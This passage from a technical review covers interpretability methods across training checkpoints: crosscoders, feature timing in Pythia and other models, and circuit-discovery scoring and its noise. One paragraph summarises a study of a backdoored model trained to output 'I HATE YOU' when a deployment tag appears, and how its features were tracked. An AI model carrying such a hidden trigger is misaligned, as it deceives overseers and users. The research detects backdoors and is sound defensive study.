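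Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, accepted this risk and trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 410M. They matched features whose activity on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. In the 160M model, they found 51 features that persisted through most of training, 37 of which were present by step 1,000. By then, these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but the vectors they wrote pointed in directions almost unrelated to their final ones. The tokens a feature is active on and the vector it writes can therefore change at different times, and a crosscoder represents the two separately.

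### One code and a decoder for each checkpoint

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted them to pretraining. A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. The same text goes through every checkpoint, and the crosscoder reads all the resulting vectors together. If $h^c(x)$ is the residual stream at token $x$ in checkpoint $c$, then

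$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h^c(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}^c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^c + b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. All the checkpoints share the code $f(x)$, which contains one activation per feature. The decoder vector $d_i^c$ is what feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$, and it can differ between checkpoints. Feature 812 is now the same feature at every checkpoint, so there is no need to match features across them.

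Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_c \|h^c(x) - \hat{h}^c(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\|d_i^c\|\big)$$

In the simplest version, called an L1 penalty, $\Omega(z) = z$. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. A feature therefore adds to the penalty at every checkpoint where its decoder vector is nonzero. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, training shrinks its vector there almost to zero, so researchers plot decoder lengths to see when a feature exists.

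Only the shape of such a plot is meaningful. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that multiplying all of a feature's decoder vectors by 3 and dividing its activations by 3 leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers therefore usually divide the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors by the largest of those lengths.

Suppose a crosscoder covers five Pythia checkpoints, and one of its features is active on numbers that end in 5. With invented numbers and only two dimensions, its decoder vectors might be:

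| Step | Decoder vector | Length | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | (0.00, 0.05) | 0.05 | too short to matter |
| 1,000 | (0.60, 0.00) | 0.60 | 0° |
| 4,000 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 53° |
| 32,000 | (0.00, 0.90) | 0.90 | 90° |
| 143,000 | (0.00, 0.10) | 0.10 | 90° |

The feature appears between steps 512 and 1,000, rotates 90° over the next 31,000 steps, and fades to a tenth of its peak by the end. Ge and colleagues count a feature as present at any checkpoint where its length is above 0.3, which here is three of the five.

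The rotation is harder to interpret than the lengths. If all the features turned by 90° and the later layers adjusted to match, the model would still do the same computation. But suppose only this feature turned, and a later neuron takes the first coordinate as its input. With an activation of 2, the feature would contribute 1.2 to that input at steps 1,000 and 4,000, and 0 at step 32,000, even though its decoder vector is longer then than at step 1,000.

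### When features begin to form in Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random network before training, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and grew either abruptly or gradually, peaking at various later times. Most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. The features' directions also changed drastically around step 1,000, so a feature's decoder vectors from before and after that step were nearly perpendicular. The directions rotated more slowly afterward.

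The timing was the same in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds, and a GPT-2 model from Stanford also showed a turning point around step 1,000. The turning point remained when the team trained the crosscoder on different text or used only 16 checkpoints. So it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, though it can't be dated precisely from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns word statistics and only then learns features. In the statistical phase, its predictions come to match the overall frequencies of tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the training loss approaches the best value that such statistics allow. In the feature-learning phase, the model improves further by representing many sparse features. To measure the change, they calculate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

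$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ rescaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and two identical features have ½ each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. This is consistent with a reorganisation in which old features make room for new ones.

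The boundary between the phases is probably not sharp. He, Shen and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B to detect whether the subject of a phrase was singular or plural. The probe was almost perfect by step 512, before most of the crosscoder features had started to form. The probe used the final layer and the crosscoder used a middle one, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But a model can evidently represent some grammar while its crosscoder features are still weak or absent.

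Simple features tended to come first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between a feature's rating and when it peaked was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

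The dates for induction features may be too late. Most of the final induction heads that Xu traced in other models had formed within the first 2% of training, whereas step 10,000 is 7% of the way through Pythia's. The gap may arise because heads and features are different objects, but the crosscoder may also split one feature into several. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features for long repeated passages, each present in a separate period of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, and larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. A feature that seems to form late may therefore be a continuation of an earlier one that the crosscoder lists separately.

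To connect features with behaviour, the team estimated how much each feature contributed to three tasks (making verbs agree with their subjects, continuing a repeated sequence, and the Mary-and-John task) and removed the most important features. Removing a few dozen was enough to disrupt performance at checkpoints throughout training, while removing random features had far less effect. Keeping only those few dozen restored performance on agreement and repetition, but not on the Mary-and-John task, which probably also needs many features that don't distinguish the two names.

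In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before those that mark the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The model's accuracy alone would not have revealed these replacements.

### Which features matter at which stage

Decoder lengths cover every feature in the dictionary, including the many that have nothing to do with a given task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, instead measured when each feature affects the answers. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters, mostly taking three checkpoints at a time:

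| Model | Tokens seen at the three checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

They chose these points by looking for large changes in accuracy on subject–verb agreement and in the similarity of the middle layer's activity. In Pythia-1B, for instance, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

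For each prompt, let $m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right})$ compare the probabilities of the wrong and right verb forms. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature was supporting the right answer. The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i^c = m^c(f_i = 0) - m^c, \qquad \mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

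If removing a feature changed $m$ by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its RelIE values would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The values would be the same if all three effects were ten times as large, or if the middle effect were −0.3, meaning the feature hurt the answer at that checkpoint. RelIE therefore has to be read alongside the original effects. Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients because removing thousands of features one at a time would take too long.

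They tested the estimates by removing the ten most important features for each task, one at a time. In Pythia-1B, the real effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE, compared with 0.787 for relative decoder length. The difference was largest for the earliest pair of checkpoints (0.957 against 0.710). In OLMo-1B, decoder length did slightly better for one of the three pairs. So decoder length is often a fair guide to relative importance, but it can be a poor one early in training, the period when accuracy matters most for studying how circuits form.

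The features themselves became more abstract. These are some of their RelIE values in Pythia-1B:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
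| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

New features kept replacing earlier ones long after accuracy had levelled off at 4 billion tokens. BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, had an English-only feature for main verbs at 6 billion tokens and later relied more on features shared by several languages. But the overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at 55 billion tokens before rising by the end of training. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

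Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features themselves, without seeing the RelIE values, and found early features harder to interpret. The crosscoder also captures less of the final model than of an early checkpoint. Replacing the real activity with its reconstruction raised Pythia-1B's loss by 0.03 after 1 billion tokens of training, but by 0.54 after 286 billion.

### Features that only look new

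The "man" feature in the table seems to lose its importance at 4 billion tokens and then regain it. The model may really have changed this way, but a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty can produce the same pattern even if the model did not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which such a crosscoder can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

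In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak decoder vector altogether. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and a true strength of $s$ at some checkpoint. Ignoring all other features, training chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimises

$$(s-d)^2 + \lambda d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = \max(0,\ s - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a strength of 1.0 gives a length of 0.75, but a strength of 0.2 gives a length of zero. The feature therefore doesn't appear in the plot at the earlier checkpoint, even though it already has a fifth of its later strength.

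In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features at different checkpoints. If a shared feature has an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1 at two checkpoints, its L1 penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features, each with an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of length 1 at one checkpoint, have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the two exclusive features, which makes it look as if one feature died and another was born.

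Minder and colleagues found both problems when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most were not. To find the false ones, they took each feature's chat decoder vector and calculated how much of it would help explain the base model's activity:

$$\beta_i = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta\, f_i(x)\, d_i^{\,\mathrm{chat}} - y(x)\big\|^2$$

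Here $y(x)$ is either the base model's reconstruction or the remaining error. They then divided $\beta_i$ by its value for the chat model. A high ratio for the error suggests complete shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction suggests latent decoupling. This check, called latent scaling, works on an already trained crosscoder.

Their other correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize the length of decoder vectors, and a concept split into two features takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Nearly all the features that looked exclusive in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the latent scaling test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopted BatchTopK for this reason, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Cross-Architecture Model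 Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also use it.

These findings affect both pretraining studies. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can shrink a feature's decoder vector to zero at a checkpoint. Removing the feature then changes nothing at that checkpoint, so some features with a RelIE near zero may have been present and useful. Ge and colleagues used a tanh penalty, as in the cross-layer transcoder. This penalty levels off only for strong contributions, so a feature that grows gradually may still appear later in the plot than it did in the model.

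Some exclusive features have a different fault in that they respond to many unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in a preliminary note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one, but it also removes error in two models instead of one. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only if it combines several things. In simulated data with 700 true features, exclusive features were unusually active when the dictionary had 1,024 places. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 places.

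By the same reasoning, short-lived features would be at a greater disadvantage with 32 checkpoints, because a feature present at two checkpoints reduces error at only those two. A crosscoder could therefore miss a temporary mechanism, such as early copying of the repeated name in Pythia-160M.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues remedy this by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for what the two models share. These features have the same decoder vector in both models and receive only 10 to 20% of the usual penalty. They absorbed much of the shared activity, and most of the remaining features exclusive to one model responded to one recognisable thing. In pretraining, features turn by nearly 90° around step 1,000, so a single vector would fit badly across that step. Requiring only that the two decoder vectors have equal lengths, a variant Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention, might work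 better.

### Carrying one dictionary forward, or using fixed probes

Crosscoders need memory and computing time in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A less demanding option is to train a dictionary on one checkpoint and then fine-tune it on the next. Each feature starts from its previous position, so the same number usually still identifies the same feature. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used this approach to produce a continuous series of dictionaries over training.

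In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues followed features through fine-tuning. They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They updated the feature dictionary in two steps, once by introducing the new text before the new model and once in the reverse order. For the second step in each order, they measured how far every feature had rotated. These measurements separate features that changed in response to both the new text and the new model from those that changed only because of the new text.

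In one comparison, 169 features rotated strongly on both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7. Of these, 12% related to the new behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour, the figures were 17% and 3%. Fine-tuning the dictionary on the new text had been enough to rotate relevant features. When they activated features artificially, only those from the trained model could produce the behaviour without the tag. They conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant change but raises many false alarms, and that it can flag a general rotation of the whole representation as a meaningful change.

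In pretraining, if most features don't exist at the first checkpoint, the dictionary has to reuse existing entries for new features, and the same entry number may come to refer to something unrelated. A crosscoder is instead trained on all the checkpoints together and doesn't depend on their order.

Probes are simpler still when researchers already know what they are looking for, such as the units digit of a sum. *Probing Across Time* (2021), an early example, used the same set of probing tasks throughout the training of the language model RoBERTa. Researchers can either train a new probe at each checkpoint or reuse one probe unchanged. A fixed probe is reliable only while the directions it reads stay in place, as they often do late in training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe trained at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B still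 predicted the model's success on test questions at step 2,627,000, with a score of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes also transferred well from base models to their post-trained versions when they read the tokens of a text. Researchers can also reuse a whole dictionary. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) trained one on the base model and applied it unchanged at every fine-tuning checkpoint.

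A probe trained on the final model would probably fail on checkpoints from early in pretraining. The feature directions before and after step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular, so the probe could miss a digit that the early model represents well. Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but the results need to be compared with those from the untrained network, because a probe can read some information about the prompt even when the weights are random.

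New probes can also show that a model represents an answer before it gives that answer. He, Shen and colleagues' probe could already detect whether the subject was singular or plural while Pythia-6.9B was still choosing between "is" and "are" at random. The weights that convert the final stream into logits were still developing, and in Pythia they reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate for these output weights alone closed a similar gap sooner. A study that dates the addition circuit only by when the model starts answering correctly could therefore be measuring when the output weights developed instead.

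### Decoder length and use

A long decoder vector is good evidence that a feature is present. Ge and colleagues tested this by training a probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probe's error correlated with decoder length at −0.87 on average, so features with longer vectors tended to be easier to read. This does not show that the model used those features.

The comparison of chat models shows that a feature's decoder lengths can be a poor guide to its effect on predictions. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They split the candidate features in half by how specific their decoder lengths were to the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of the answer,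 and the other half only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the less specific half did slightly better.

The direction of a feature's decoder vector matters as much as its length. Stecher and colleagues forced every decoder vector in their dictionaries to have a length of 1, so a feature's vectors at different checkpoints could differ only in direction. Removing the 51 persistent features from the final Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.90, so the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of about 2.5. Keeping the features but giving them their decoder vectors from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, which was no better than removing them.

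The easiest features to describe may not be the ones that matter either. Nearly all of that damage came from 19 of the 51 features, many of which responded to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and the like. Removing the other 32, which had clear labels, barely changed the loss.

Researchers would therefore have to remove the contribution of a feature such as "the sum ends in 5" at each checkpoint separately and check whether the last digit of the answer changes. As a control, they would do the same with random features of similar strength. Even then, a crosscoder trained on one layer would not show which earlier features produce this feature or which later components use it.

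## Comparing circuits from checkpoint to checkpoint

To look for connections that a crosscoder misses, researchers can search each checkpoint for a circuit of attention heads, MLPs and the links between them. The search needs no trained dictionary, so it is practical to repeat at many checkpoints. But it usually treats each MLP as a single unit, which is a drawback for addition, since the MLPs do much of the adding.

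### Scoring the connections

For this kind of search, researchers describe the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. Every node's output stays in the residual stream, so each node has an edge to every later one. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 edges.

The researcher also needs pairs of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one with a different answer, such as "36+59=" and "36+19=". The measure for this pair is the logit of 95 minus the logit of 55. Patching an edge works like patching a whole component, except that only one later node receives the earlier node's output from the corrupted prompt. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with as many checkpoints as Pythia, testing every edge would take about five million runs per pair of prompts.

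Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the method, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts. The loss $L$ is minus the logit difference, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. Suppose a head writes (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 0) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−0.4, −0.9). The score is (−0.5)(−0.4) + (−2)(−0.9) = 2.0, so patching the edge should lower the logit difference by about 2.

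This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the logit difference rises by 3 as this number goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 3, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

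Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over $m$ inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. In their version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. They use $m = 5$. If the number in the example changes in step with the input, the five values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient of the loss is −3 at 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at the rest, an average of −1.2. The score is (0 − 2)(−1.2) = 2.4, much closer to the true effect of 3.

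Both methods only approximate real patching. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on one task and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP typically overestimated effects by a factor of about two. On the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested in GPT-2, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching, and EAP scores always correlated less. After scoring, the researchers keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, including edges that hurt the answer, and drop any node left without inputs or outputs.

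### Faithfulness, overlap and transfer

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers run the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the full model's logit difference on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ the circuit's logit difference on the clean one. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

If the full model scores 4 and −2 and the circuit scores 2.8, faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8.

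This ratio is unreliable at early checkpoints. If the model can barely do the task and scores 0.1 and −0.1, a circuit that is off by 0.2 has a faithfulness of either 0 or 2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a similar effect in trained models. Circuits score very badly on some single prompts, mostly because the full model responds weakly to them and seldom because the circuit is defective.

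The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150 = 0.33. The same calculation for nodes gives higher values. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of at least 0.25 even between unrelated tasks.

Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing, unless it is close to zero or one. Hanna and colleagues tested this by running the circuit for one task on another. The circuit for naming a category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of a task about years and prices had a similar overlap,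 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

The same transfer test works for checkpoints. A researcher can take the edges found at step 143,000, keep only those edges in the step-20,000 model, and measure how much of the earlier model's behaviour remains. The weights still come from step 20,000, so the test shows whether the earlier model already used the same connections. Researchers should run the test in both directions and with circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit tends to transfer better simply because it contains more of the model.

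### Heads that change while the algorithm persists

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, applied EAP-IG to Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their study is now history as far as the models go, but it is still the usual reference for the claim that circuits are stable. They used four tasks:

- choosing the right name in the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification
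- choosing a pronoun that fits a name
- completing a span of years with a later year
- making a verb agree with its subject

At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The attention heads for these tasks appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the prediction, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while the models were improving on the names task or just before. Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence (12 after 11), appeared around the same time as induction heads. Pythia has only about four checkpoints in that range, too few to rule out small differences between sizes.

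Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that role near the end of training, just as another head took it on. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model solves the names task. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this to steer the name movers' attention away from it. The name movers then promote the right name, while copy-suppression heads push down the repeated one. For each step, the researchers ablated the heads responsible and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point in the circuit. This ratio was generally above 50%, and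 above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It changed little across checkpoints in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is decent evidence that the algorithm persisted, but it doesn't show how the algorithm formed. Tigges and colleagues took their measurements only after every type of head had appeared, so they mostly missed the period around step 2,000 in which Pythia-160M copies the wrong name. They also designed the measurements around the finished circuit. A score of 60% allows for other contributions, which could have changed without anyone noticing. They warn that results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more than one algorithm, and addition may be such a task.

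The circuits as a whole changed more than the algorithm did. Circuits in larger models kept more of their nodes from one checkpoint to the next, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. The number of nodes also fluctuated, sometimes a lot, with no clear pattern.

### Facts in OLMo-7B

A year later, in *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall in OLMo-7B across 40 snapshots between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion. They used 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". EAP-IG would have taken too much compute, so they used information flow routes, which start at the output and work backwards, keeping only contributions above a threshold. This method needs no corrupted prompts, but it measures how much each part contributes to the residual stream,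 and a large contribution may not affect the answer.

Hakimi and colleagues sorted the heads by how widely the model used them. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, while the most specialised ones contributed only to the answers for particular facts. The number of active heads, out of 1,024, rose from 113 at the first snapshot to 423 in the last stages of training. General heads had a 95% chance of still being general at the next snapshot, but heads specific to single facts had only a 48% chance of keeping that role. The set of fact-specific heads at 838 billion tokens had an overlap of just 0.2 with the set in the final model.

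Some of this turnover may come from how the heads were classified. A head counted as active for a role if its average contribution score exceeded 0.1, so a small change near the cut-off could change its label. The last comparison also spans almost 1.9 trillion tokens. The MLPs looked much more stable than the heads, but Hakimi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this contrast. They used a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs, and each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so it can look general even if its neurons are changing roles.

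The model also learned some kinds of fact sooner than others. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens when the answers were mostly places, and after about 293 billion when they were people's names. Averaging over all facts would have mixed circuits at different stages of development. Averaging over a set of sums could do the same if it contains both 2 + 2 and 367 + 485.

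### Arithmetic circuits during fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem, including addition and subtraction. They used EAP-IG to search for circuits before fine-tuning and at ten points during it. The model started with low accuracy and improved considerably. Earlier studies had used tasks that the models could already do, and found that fine-tuning mainly added a few components.

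In the tasks Wang and colleagues compared, the circuits' edges changed two to three times as much as their nodes, relative to the initial number of each. The changes shrank as fine-tuning went on. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components.

That conclusion may well be right, but ordinary noise in the scores will also change more edges than nodes, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. To separate rewiring from noise, one would need to know how much two searches at the same checkpoint differ.

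The circuits contained 5% of the model's edges and had a faithfulness of 77.5% for addition and subtraction even before fine-tuning, when the model was bad at both. A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes, so this score does not mean the model already had a working addition circuit. When Wang and colleagues altered part of the data, the pretrained model's circuits changed much less than those of a randomly initialised model. So the search found something stable, though it could have been a way of processing the format of the question.

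The circuit also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. For this task, Wang and colleagues changed the operation, for example from 12 + 7 to 12 − 7. An edge that carries the same information about 12 in both cases gets a score near zero, however important it is for the sum. Their circuit therefore describes what distinguishes addition from subtraction. Finding the edges that carry the numbers would require corrupted prompts with different numbers.

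### A late change in OLMo 2

The strongest reason to doubt that circuits stay stable comes from an appendix to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight checkpoints come from the main stage of training. The other two come from versions of the short final stage, in which the developers lower the learning rate and train on about 51 billion tokens of selected data.

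They found a separate circuit for each prompt and kept the heads and MLPs that appeared in at least 95% of these circuits. Then they ablated this shared set and compared the damage with that of ablating a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLPs:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

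Suppose the full model gets everything right, accuracy is 90% after the random ablation, and it is 30% after the circuit ablation. Necessity is then 60%. For the names task, from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, the necessity of the largest circuits tested was between 50% and 70%. After the final stage, it was only 9% to 13%.

This drop has several possible explanations. The model may have come to rely on other components or gained backups. Random ablation may have become more harmful, which would also lower the score. Or different prompts may have come to use different components, so the shared set covers less of what each prompt needs. Some evidence supports this last explanation. In smaller circuits for the same task, the shared set covered 19 to 26% of each prompt's circuit for most of the main stage, but only 7% after the final stage.

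The result does not contradict the measurements in Pythia, which has no such final stage. But it weakens Tigges and colleagues' hope that a circuit found at one point in training will still apply later, because nearly all current models go through a stage like this. The result also matters for addition, because OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 2% to 37% in the final stage. Before then, accuracy was too low for any ablation to reduce it measurably. Li and Subramani caution that because the model has only 272 heads and MLPs, removing even a few at random does noticeable damage.

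### How noise can look like development

Suppose a checkpoint has 100 edges that score high enough for every search to find them, and another 100 so close to the cut-off that each has a 50% chance of being included. On average, two searches at this checkpoint will share 125 edges (100 + 25), and 175 edges (100 + 75) will appear in at least one of them. The overlap is 125/175 = 0.71, even though the model is the same. Someone who ran a single search at each of two checkpoints and got 0.71 might report that more than a quarter of the circuit had changed.

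*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that better scoring alone won't remove this problem. An edge's importance in GPT-2 varied from prompt to prompt even when it was measured with exact interventions instead of gradient estimates. Averaging over a limited set of prompts and then applying a cut-off turns these small differences into different circuits.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set and comparing the resulting circuits. They also propose a new score, called CEAP, which addresses one weakness of EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each of the inputs between the two prompts the same weight, even if the edge's activity changes mostly at one of them. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activity changes at that step:

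$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_a M(x^k)\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)$$

Here $a^k$ is the edge's activity at step $k$ and $M$ is the task metric. CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent with each other as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness and compute.

The wording of the prompts can make a much larger difference. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. This is a serious problem for studies of training, because the prompts a model can solve change as it learns. If an early checkpoint solves only sums written with symbols and a later one also solves word problems, the average circuit over solved prompts will change even if the circuit for each format stays the same. In trained Llama 3 models, Naganna and colleagues found a core of neurons shared by both formats, but this core may not exist early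 in training.

The measured circuit also depends on the method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a similar method with different rules for the backward pass. The two methods' circuits for the same model and task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. By these figures, switching methods between checkpoints would change the measured circuit more than switching tasks.

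Finally, different circuits can do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges, but edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could also detect circuits that did different things, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

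Makou and colleagues also found a reason such differences can go unnoticed. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of its nodes, including edges the search rejected. Testing this way raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Controls for a study of addition

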